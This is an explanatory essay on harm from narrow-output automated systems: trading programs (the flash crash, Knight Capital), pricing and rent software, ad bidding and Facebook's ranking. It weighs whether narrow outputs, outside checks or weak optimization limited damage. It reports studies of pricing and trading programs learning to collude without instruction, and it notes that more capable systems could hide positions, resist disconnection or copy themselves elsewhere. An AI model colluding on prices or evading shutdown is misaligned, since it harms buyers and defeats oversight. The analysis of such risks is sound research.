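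In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, over his trading on that day and others. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. His program kept large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them as the price moved, so that they were unlikely to be filled. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

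Anyone trading E-minis can see how many contracts other traders want to buy or sell at the ten nearest price levels in each direction, but not who placed the orders. A large block of sell orders suggests that the price is about to fall, so other traders may lower their own prices or withdraw. A program that can only place and cancel orders can therefore still mislead people.

How much Sarao contributed to the crash is disputed. Prosecutors said his orders added to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. Sceptics reply that he used similar methods on many days without a crash and had switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall. According to the 2010 findings, the large sale and the reaction to it caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues' data cannot settle the question because they include only orders that led to a trade.

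### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed American shares. Old code on one of its servers cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight's staff installed new code on the router to prepare for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

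Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so it would stop after filling the customer's order. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't test Power Peg again. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which kept sending smaller orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the originals.

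In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

Knight lost an average of about $115 per trade, a minor error for a firm of its size. But its router completed nearly 1,500 trades a second, so the losses averaged about $10 million a minute. As in the earlier example of a faulty trading program, almost all the damage came from the speed of trading and the delay in stopping it.

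Knight missed several chances to stop it sooner. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit but was not connected to anything that could block orders. At the average rate at which the positions grew, they would have passed that limit in about a second.

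Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened but could not quickly identify the cause. They had no written procedure for such an incident and looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

### Who paid, and why the loss did not spread

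Knight and therefore its owners bore the loss on the unwanted shares. The SEC found that the event also left the firm with significant capital problems. Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

Knight's orders affected other traders through prices. In 37 of the 154 companies, the share price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in those shares. Some people trading them got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

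Knight's purchases and sales also nearly balanced. If the whole market had fallen 5 percent before Knight could close its positions, it would have lost $175 million on the shares it had bought and gained about $158 million on those it had sold. If all $6.65 billion had been purchases, the same fall would have cost Knight more than $330 million on top of its other losses. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that anyone designed this balance. A firm that failed before paying for its trades could have passed losses on to others.

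### What a software fault can show

Knight's router was not maximizing any metric when it sent more orders, and the firm's profit, which its systems were meant to increase, collapsed. The case is therefore not evidence that optimizing a flawed proxy is dangerous. The fund's program in 2010 was not maximizing anything either, although the fast traders around it were seeking profit.

Knight's fault is still relevant to the action space, because the basic bound holds for any objective and also for a system with none. The router could only place orders in shares, and the firm's own checks had failed. In 45 minutes, the router's rapid orders, which served no objective, nearly ruined a large firm and distorted the share prices of dozens of companies.

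Orders can do more harm than this loss. A program trying to do harm could have bought without selling, chosen the shares with the fewest waiting orders, or started when the market was already in trouble, as it was in May 2010. The router did none of this deliberately. The worst result possible with a narrow set of actions is likely to be much worse than the result of a random fault.

The router's limits did rule out other kinds of harm. It could not hide the positions from Knight's staff, argue against being disconnected, or move itself to another firm's computers, so people could stop it once they had identified it.

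### What officials say about AI trading in 2026

Regulators tightened the rules after both events, but trading software has also changed. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents could amplify market swings if many responded the same way to the same events. She said the danger would be greater if their objectives drifted from what their users or the public wanted. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* also reports her saying that investors still used AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of autonomous agents could grow rapidly.

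The following month, the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent advances in AI had already increased the risks from cyberattacks and operational failures. Warnings about trading have been more conditional. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes the committee's own November assessment, which considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information.

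Officials judge that AI has already raised the risk to financial firms' computer systems, and they expect the risk from trading to grow as firms give AI agents more independence. The 2010 flash crash makes the concern about trading plausible, because many firms' separate programs withdrew from the market within minutes of each other. If firms build their agents on the same few AI models, the agents could respond more alike than those programs did, although no real crisis has tested this yet.

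Breeden also doubts that a person can realistically supervise everything an agent does, as Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports. The Bank is studying market-wide circuit breakers and kill switches with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. The E-mini pause shows that such a switch can halt trading before anyone understands the problem. Knight's staff spent 45 minutes looking for the cause while the orders kept going out.

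## Bidding and pricing algorithms: what setting a number can do

Pricing and bidding programs have the smallest action space of the systems compared here. Each output is one number, such as the price of a book, the rent for a flat or a bid for an advertising slot. The harm that number can do depends largely on whether people can refuse to pay it.

### A book for $23 million

In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics book by Peter Lawrence. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Heer, 2011) quotes Eisen's account, which says the site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

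Eisen worked out that the two sellers of new copies were using software to set their prices based on each other's. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) names them as profnath and bordeebook. Profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, so its copy was always slightly cheaper. Bordeebook charged 1.270589 times profnath's price. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one.

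Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At this rate, a price doubles roughly every three rounds, so $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Somebody then noticed, and the next day profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed with $134.97, as the newsletter AskWoody reported.

Either rule would have been reasonable against a seller who set prices by hand. Together they kept the prices rising because the product of their multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook had used 1.001 instead, the product would have been just under 1 and both prices would have slowly fallen towards zero.

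The $23 million price did no harm, because nobody had to pay it and anyone who wanted to read the book could buy a used copy. The case shows that an absurd price is harmless when every buyer can ignore it, but it doesn't test Goodhart's law, because neither program was maximizing anything.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A buyer is less protected if every available seller charges too much, so economists have asked whether pricing programs could learn to avoid competing with each other without anyone telling them to.

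Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which separate programs set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates. For every situation it might face, the table has an entry for each price it could charge, which estimates the profit that would follow from then on. The situation is the set of prices that all sellers charged in the previous period. After each period, the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

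new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation).

The number α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. Two sellers and 15 possible prices give 225 situations and 3,375 entries in each table.

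Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 percent is what competing sellers would earn and 100 percent is what they would earn if they set prices together as a monopoly. In the main experiments with two sellers, the programs typically reached 70 to 90 percent. If competition would bring each seller £100 a day and monopoly pricing £150, each would earn £142.50 at 85 percent. Profits fell to 64 percent on this scale with three sellers and 56 percent with four, so more competitors helped buyers but did not restore competitive prices.

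To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the old level. An invented example shows why this could discourage undercutting. Two sellers each earn £10 a day at the high price. One undercuts and earns £14 for a day, but over the next four days it earns £6, £7, £8 and £9. Its £4 gain on the first day is followed by £10 in losses, so it ends up £6 worse off than if it had kept the high price.

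### Whether the programs really punish each other

Later work has confirmed the high prices but disputed this explanation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the simulation and found that a one-period undercut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had said. It then froze each program and calculated the most profitable way for its rival to deviate from the high price. That deviation raised the rival's profits by 17.5 percent on average. The programs kept prices high because they had stopped trying alternatives.

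*Learning to Charge More* (2025) likewise argues that high prices need no scheme of reward and punishment. It cites work by Asker and colleagues in which programs that learned only from the prices they had charged could hold prices close to the monopoly level. A small change to the learning rule, which had the programs also work out what other prices would have earned them, led them to price competitively.

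Buyers pay the same high price whichever account is right, but the difference matters for the Goodhart argument that stronger optimization causes more harm. On the newer account, buyers overpay partly because the programs optimize badly. A seller with a better program would undercut its rival and collect the extra 17.5 percent, and prices would fall, at least until the rival adapted. But better programs could also learn to punish more effectively, so improving them may not solve the problem.

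### Learning time and realism

Critics point out that simulated programs need a very long time to learn. In Calvano and colleagues' main example, the programs took about 850,000 periods on average to settle. At one price change a day, that would take more than 2,300 years.

One reply is that better methods learn faster. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment by Hettich that replaced the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. The network learned to collude sooner, though final profits were slightly lower.

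Another reply is that a company could train its program in a simulation before using it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* weakens this reply. It reports that coordination fell by 80 percent when trained programs from separate runs were paired without further learning. Each program had learned to coordinate with one particular partner. Two companies that trained their programs separately would be in a similar position, unless the programs kept learning after they began interacting.

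*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments on learned collusion use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is widely used in real pricing. The simulations therefore show that algorithms can learn to collude, but they give little indication of how common this is.

### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread.

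A station might adopt software because its local market is already changing, which would confuse cause and effect. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on adoption decisions made at the brand's headquarters, which are unlikely to depend on conditions around one station.

In the working paper by Assad and her co-authors, adopting the software raised profit margins by 9 percent, but only for stations with a competitor nearby. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted it and rose by 28 percent when both did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because stations without competitors should also have gained if it had only helped stations predict demand or cut costs.

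The study observed prices from outside, so it does not show how margins rose. *Learning to Charge More* notes that the study could not see any learning inside the programs. The effect is also easy to exaggerate, since the margin is only a small part of the price. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre before, a 28 percent rise in its margin would add about 2.2 cents per litre, or about €1.12 for 50 litres.

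### Collusion among trading programs

Learned restraint could also affect financial markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders who have private information about what an asset is worth. Each trader's program outputs the size of one order. A larger order would earn more if the price stayed the same, but it moves the price and reveals the trader's information. The traders would all earn more if they all placed smaller orders, but each has an incentive to place larger orders than the rest.

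The programs learned to restrain their trading without communicating, in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, they used price triggers. They traded cautiously as long as the price behaved as expected, and aggressively for a time if it moved too far, which punished anyone who had traded too aggressively. When there was more random trading, bad luck could produce the same restraint. A program that lost money by chance on a large order lowered its estimate of how profitable large orders were and rarely tried them again, so the estimate stayed too low.

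The danger is almost the reverse of the one in the flash crash, when programs withdrew or sold too fast. Here, prices absorb information more slowly, and traders without that information get worse terms. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and the researchers say there was none. His objection to the word is fair and may matter in court, but it doesn't affect the finding about profits. A stronger objection is that the result comes from a simulation, and there is no evidence yet from real trading comparable to the evidence on petrol stations.

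### RealPage and the price of rent

Renters are easier to overcharge than book buyers because they need somewhere to live, moving costs money, and landlords across a city may use the same software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), landlords use a RealPage program for nearly a quarter of American rentals in multifamily buildings.

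The Justice Department alleged that the rent-setting software relied on private data that competing landlords supplied, and that it included features to limit rent cuts and align competitors' prices. Such software would not have to discover cooperation by trial and error.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) compared rents and occupancy at buildings with and without pricing software from 2005 to 2019. They found that the software had the benefit of making rents respond faster to the market, so rents fell further in downturns and rose further in recoveries. But landlords using the same software behaved more like a single company maximizing its total profit than like competitors. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the resulting markup at an average of $25 a month per flat, across about 4.2 million flats.

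That is $105 million a month, or about $1.3 billion a year. Other estimates are higher than $25. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) give $53 in slides from the same month, and the White House economists estimated $70, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, as NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* reports. The gap between $25 and $70 shows how much the estimate depends on the model. Calder-Wang and Kim also caution in the slides that their result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". Pooled information can change rents even if landlords do not coordinate, a more innocent possibility that Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are investigating in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

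### How the RealPage cases ended

The Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents. The company may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and it must remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, Newsday reported when the parties announced the deal. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four (Mondaq's *Last Year's Rent*).

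Renters had brought their own case against RealPage and dozens of landlords. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million on 15 October 2026. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the landlords deny the allegations and the court has not decided who is right. The site does not list RealPage among the settling defendants.

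The settlements cover renters over seven years, but their $360 million equals about three and a half months of overcharging on the lowest estimate of the markup. The comparison is rough because the set of buildings changed over time, but it suggests that the courts recovered a small share of any loss, and did so late.

Several states are still pursuing claims against RealPage. Some have also appealed the renters' settlements, which could stop the states from seeking damages, and 25 more states support that appeal (Perlman, 2026, *States Back AGs' 6th Circ. Bid To Keep RealPage Rent Claims*). In Washington, D.C., a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's case (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

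### The law on pricing software

American federal law prohibits agreements to fix prices. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains that companies generally break no law if they arrive at the same high price independently. In August 2025 a federal appeals court applied this rule in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed the same pricing software. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*, the court held that choosing the same supplier did not break the law without an agreement among the hotels. The court added that software that pools confidential prices could be treated differently.

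States have gone further:

| State | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Bans shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data, if they are part of a conspiracy or if someone coerces others to follow them | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans software that uses competitors' private data to advise landlords on rents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Bans landlords from setting rents on the advice of coordinating software | Partly blocked since September 2026 |
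| New Jersey | Bans landlords from paying for software that coordinates rents using private data | Takes effect in July 2027 |

National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes the first two laws, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) covers the others. The New York judge found that the state's ban probably restricts too much speech because it does not distinguish between public and private data. Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) reports that she treated a recommended rent as commercial speech and called the decision a "close call". The state has asked her to reconsider. Its separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force.

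Most of these rules target shared data or an agreement. If two petrol stations used separate programs that each learned to keep prices high, they would probably break none of them. The outside check is therefore weakest in the case that Calvano and colleagues simulated, where nobody intended the high prices.

### Automated bidding for advertisements

An advertiser can hand its bidding to software by setting a target return. Suppose a shop wants at least £4 of sales for every £1 it spends. For each slot, the software predicts how much the advertisement will sell to the person about to see it. A 2 percent chance of a £50 sale is worth £1 on average, so the software can bid 25p:

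bid = m × (chance of a sale × value of the sale) ÷ target return.

The multiplier m starts at 1. The software raises it to win more slots when the average return is above the target, and lowers it when the return falls short.

The metric gives the advertisement credit for sales that would have happened anyway, so software that maximizes it may spend heavily on people who had already decided to buy. The shop itself bears most of that cost and can switch the software off.

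In *Autobidding with Constraints* (2019), Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved a limit on how much value bidding programs can waste between them. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the total value to advertisers is at least half of the best possible total once the programs have settled on their bids.

In an invented case that comes close to that limit, a bakery and a plumber each want at least £1 of sales per £1 spent. The first slot would bring the bakery £100 of sales, and nobody else wants it, so the bakery gets it for nothing. The second slot would bring the plumber £99 of sales but the bakery only £5. The bakery can spend up to £105 across both slots and still meet its target, so it bids £105 for the second slot and beats the plumber, who cannot pay more than £99. The bakery pays £99 for £5 of sales. Total sales are £105, but they would have been £199 if the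 plumber had won the second slot.

The winners' payments keep the loss from getting much worse. Whenever the wrong advertiser wins a slot, it pays at least what the slot was worth to the right one. Total payments cannot exceed total sales, so the slots the right advertisers lost were worth no more to them than total sales. The slots they won cannot be worth more than total sales either. The best possible total sales are therefore at most twice the actual total.

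This limit holds for any number of advertisers, but it covers only value to advertisers. It leaves out effects on the people who see the advertisements and on those who never get to see them.

### Who gets to see a job advertisement

For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job and housing advertisements on Facebook and gave the different job advertisements the same budget and target audience. Facebook's auction then decided who saw each advertisement, partly by predicting who would respond.

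In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for advertisements for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for jobs at taxi companies. Delivery of the housing advertisements also differed by race, and the researchers had not asked for any of these differences. Delivery remained skewed when they made the pictures almost completely transparent, and so detectable only by software. People's reactions to the pictures therefore could not explain the skew, and Facebook's automated analysis of the images probably did.

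Part of the skew may reflect real differences in who wants or qualifies for a job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by comparing ads for jobs with similar requirements, such as delivering pizzas for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Facebook still showed the Domino's ad to a higher proportion of men than the Instacart ad, in line with the gender split in each company's existing workforce. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests a platform can avoid it.

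In March 2019, shortly before Ali and colleagues released their paper, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. This did not address the problem the paper reported, which arose after the advertiser had chosen its audience. Meta agreed to address that problem for housing advertisements in a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, under which it also paid a fine of about $115,000. The system it built, introduced in 2023, compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the people eligible to see it. If the groups differ too much by sex or estimated race, the system adjusts the advertisement's standing in later auctions. The system still only outputs a number, so the improvement came from changing the number's purpose, as with the re-ranked feeds on X.

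Narrow outputs limit the kinds of harm that pricing and bidding programs can cause. A price can make people pay too much or go without, and a bid can keep an offer from reaching them. Neither can forge a document or break into a computer, which is one reason to watch language-model agents that run whole shops more closely than programs that only set prices. The total harm depends on how many people need what is for sale and how badly they need it. The two price multipliers that made a book about flies cost $23 million did no damage, but the same multipliers could kill patients within days if they set the prices of the only two supplies of a life-saving drug.

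## Whether narrow outputs, outside checks or weak optimization held the damage down

The sellers of the $23 million book cut their prices after somebody noticed it, and exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the flash crash. People let the software make individual decisions but still intervened. The claim that nobody moderated these systems is therefore wrong for most of them, and narrow outputs are only one possible explanation for the limited harm.

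### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Why harm stayed limited | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow outputs | The system could only rank posts, place orders or set a number | Harm stays limited even when every check fails |
| Outside checks | Rules, staff and exchanges blocked, reversed or stopped bad outputs | Harm jumps when a check fails or someone removes it |
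| Weak or short-sighted optimization | Most systems predicted the next reaction or followed a fixed rule, and did not plan | Harm grows when a system gets a better model or looks further ahead |
| Freedom to leave | Users, buyers and counterparties (the traders on the other side of a deal) could go elsewhere | Harm is worst where people cannot leave |

These predictions can all be true at once. If harm rises tenfold when a check fails and then levels off, the check had been limiting the harm, but the narrow outputs may also have kept it from rising further.

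Checks are the easiest of the four to study because companies and regulators introduce and withdraw them on known dates, while the system's outputs stay the same.

### Three checks on share trading

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to reject orders before they reach an exchange if they exceed a preset credit limit or if their price or size looks like a mistake. The rule was already in effect when Knight's router malfunctioned in 2012, and Knight later paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under it.

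Price bands limit how far a share's price can move in a short time. The SEC approved them in May 2012, after trying simpler trading pauses from June 2010 (SEC, *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*). Each band is centred on the average price of trades over the previous five minutes (SEC order reprinted by Justia, 2024). The bands originally extended 5 percent either side for large companies and some funds, and 10 percent for other shares, and both widths doubled around the opening and the close (WatersTechnology, *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*).

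If a large company's shares have averaged $40, they can trade between $38 and $42. If the price stays at either end of that range for 15 seconds, trading in the shares pauses for at least five minutes. As the price drops, the average and the range drop with it, so the rule slows a fall without limiting its total size.

Exchanges can also cancel a trade if its price was clearly erroneous. This helps someone who sold for a penny, but it may discourage people from buying at half price in a panic, because they can't be sure of keeping the shares. A commenter quoted in the SEC's *Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2017) complained that the mismatch between the cancellation rules and the price bands added to the uncertainty in volatile markets.

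### The price bands on 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, worries about the Chinese economy led investors to sell heavily as American markets opened. According to the SEC staff report *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 was 7.8 percent below Friday's close by 9:35 a.m. By 9:40 it had risen above its opening price.

Other funds fell much further. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), 19 percent of exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one, dropped by 20 percent or more. One financial adviser said his clients lost $5.5 million in three minutes. He had set stop-loss orders to sell after a 15 percent fall, but the sales went through after falls of 30 percent.

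Trading paused 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of the pauses were in just 327 exchange-traded products. Six of the 41 biggest companies fell more than 20 percent below Friday's close soon after they opened, but the bands paused trading in only one of them. The doubled bands help to explain this, because a share that opened 10 percent down could fall almost 10 percent more without leaving its band, for a total fall of about 19 percent. The band then moved down with the share price.

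Many pauses also came at the wrong moment. BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015) counts 773 pauses at the upper edge of a price band and 505 at the lower edge, so most interrupted a rise. Once a fund had fallen to an unrealistic price, a quick return to normal could trigger another pause. BlackRock sells exchange-traded funds and has an interest in blaming the rules, but its two figures add up to the SEC's total.

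Another safeguard would have stopped all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent. The official index, which served as the safeguard's proxy for the market, fell only 5.2 percent because it used Friday's prices for companies whose shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. By 9:35 only 38 percent of the index's companies listed there had started trading. At live prices, the shares held by the main S&P 500 fund were down 8 percent, past the threshold for a halt.

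The bands appear to have helped in 2015, compared with May 2010, when some shares sold for a penny. But in late 2010 the SEC also banned the stub quotes behind those trades. The crashes themselves were different too. The 2010 crash came in the afternoon and involved one very large sale. The 2015 crash followed bad news from abroad and came at the opening, when fewer orders are usually waiting. Comparing the two cannot show how much the bands reduced the harm.

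The trading on August 24, 2015 counts against the idea that freedom to leave protects markets. Traders who left protected themselves but made prices worse for everyone who still had to sell. In the opening minutes, the number of shares that traders offered to buy or sell near the current price was more than 70 percent below normal for the largest companies and more than 90 percent below normal for exchange-traded products. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses in funds to this withdrawal and to a surge in trading.

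People disagree about how much the rules were to blame. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, the SEC study found that opening procedures and trading rules made the day worse. Late openings made it hard to work out what a fund's shares were worth. But InvestmentNews points out that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. It adds that the study reached no clear conclusion about the cause.

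Regulators and exchanges have since repaired several faults. When nobody traded a share in the opening auction, exchanges used to centre its first band halfway between the opening offers to buy and sell. That midpoint could be far from a sensible price, and exchanges stopped using it in July 2016, according to a later SEC document. Under an amendment described in the Federal Register (2017), a pause now lasts until the share's main exchange has reopened trading, even if that takes more than ten minutes. A further amendment, reprinted by GovInfo, made the bands permanent and ended the doubling at the opening.

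### What a working order limit would have saved Knight

By its own figures, Knight lost about 7 cents on every dollar of its unwanted positions. If it had connected its $2 million limit to the router, the loss on a position of that size would have been about $140,000 at the same rate, instead of more than $460 million.

The router and the orders it could send are the same in both cases, so the working limit accounts for the whole difference. But the case with the limit is calculated rather than observed, and it assumes that staff would have left the limit on when it began to block customers' orders too.

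Firms have little reason to publicize errors that their limits catch, so real comparisons are rare. A mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022 is close to one. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, and the rest went to a program to sell in portions, which had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order.

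Citigroup is much larger than Knight, and its problem started with a typing error, so the two firms are not a matched pair. Still, within Citigroup's one order, the part that the controls blocked did no damage, while the part that passed briefly pushed down European share prices.

For trading programs, whether a loss was small or ruinous depended mostly on outside checks. The programs' outputs were limited to orders, so the damage was financial and cutting off the orders was enough to end it. Weak optimization explains little, because Knight's router pursued no goal and still nearly destroyed the firm.

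### How Facebook moderated its feed

Facebook barely moderated posts in Myanmar in 2017 but intervened far more in the United States three years later. Abril (2020), in *Facebook reveals that massive amounts of misinformation flooded its service*, reports that Facebook put warning labels on more than 180 million posts containing election misinformation between March and 3 November 2020.

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Facebook's fact-checking system worked. Facebook passed suspicious posts to independent fact-checkers. If they rated a post false, Facebook labelled it and similar posts, and ranked them lower so that fewer people saw them. If a Page, the type of account that politicians and brands use, received two such ratings in 90 days, Facebook reduced the visibility of everything the Page posted. For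 a Group, the threshold was three.

Facebook also demotes borderline posts, which come close to breaking its rules but don't break them. Mark Zuckerberg explained in November 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, wherever the company draws the line. Stricter rules would therefore only move the point where engagement peaks. Demoting posts more heavily as they approach the line is meant to remove the extra engagement.

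Internal warnings led Facebook to change the ranking formula too. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the company had given an angry reaction five times the weight of a like in 2017, and that employees warned this could favour harmful posts. Facebook lowered the weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence but used the site as much as before.

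The ranker produced the same kind of list throughout, so the improvement came from people correcting the metric. Such corrections can be slow, and in this case the weight took three years to reach zero. The evidence is a newspaper's account of internal research, which outsiders cannot easily check.

### A feed with and without emergency measures

Around the 2020 election, Facebook added temporary "break the glass" measures. One, the "virality circuit breaker", was meant to slow the spread of misinformation, much as an exchange pauses trading in a falling share. Two days after the vote, the company confirmed that it was demoting election misinformation and limiting the spread of election livestreams, according to Axios' *Facebook confirms new steps to curb election misinformation* (2020).

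González-Bailón and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta researchers, traced about a billion posts that American adults had reshared between July 2020 and January 2021. They looked most closely at the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of these false. The table shows the average number of reshares for these widely shared posts.

| Period | Emergency measures | False posts | All posts |
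|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 8 October | Few | 770 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Many | 495 | 928 |
| 11 to 31 December | Few | 572 | 885 |
| January | Many | 534 | 798 |

In the second period, average reshares fell by more than a third for false posts, but by only about 2 percent for all posts. When Facebook withdrew the measures in December, the average rose again for false posts while it kept falling for all posts. Outside checks would produce this pattern. January fits less well, because average reshares fell no faster for false posts than for all posts that month.

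The effect on views was larger. Widely shared false posts received about 50 million views a day at the start of July and almost none just before the election. In December, the number of such posts rose about tenfold.

Two things confound the comparison. The decline began in July, months before the emergency measures, so other changes must have contributed. González-Bailón and colleagues suspect that Facebook was already tightening moderation, but Meta did not give the academic authors the details they requested. Facebook also introduced many measures at once. "We can't really say which one of them mattered," co-author David Lazer told Northeastern University.

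The researchers also did not know how many false posts people were trying to spread. They argue that the supply should have grown as the election approached, which would make the fall more impressive. But they could count only the posts that fact-checkers had rated, and Facebook demoted posts once they were rated false. Views of false posts also jumped the day after the election, while the measures were in force. Either the measures did not suit the new rumours, or moderators could not keep up with them.

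People also found ways around the checks. The penalty for repeated false posts covered Pages and Groups but not ordinary users, who started 89 percent of the widely shared false posts. About 1 percent of users accounted for most reshares of misinformation.

The measures also complicate other research. Jackson (2024) explains in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that critics of the 2023 Facebook feed experiment objected to these temporary changes to the algorithm.

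Emergency moderation probably reduced the spread of false posts sharply for a time. The evidence does not establish how much harm this prevented, because views of a false post are only one step towards harm. Facebook had withdrawn many of the measures by the end of December, and rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January. The study cannot show whether keeping the measures would have affected the riot.

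### European action on recommender design

The European Union has begun to regulate ranking itself. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates (Article 34) and take effective measures against them (Article 35). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how the European Commission has applied these duties to TikTok.

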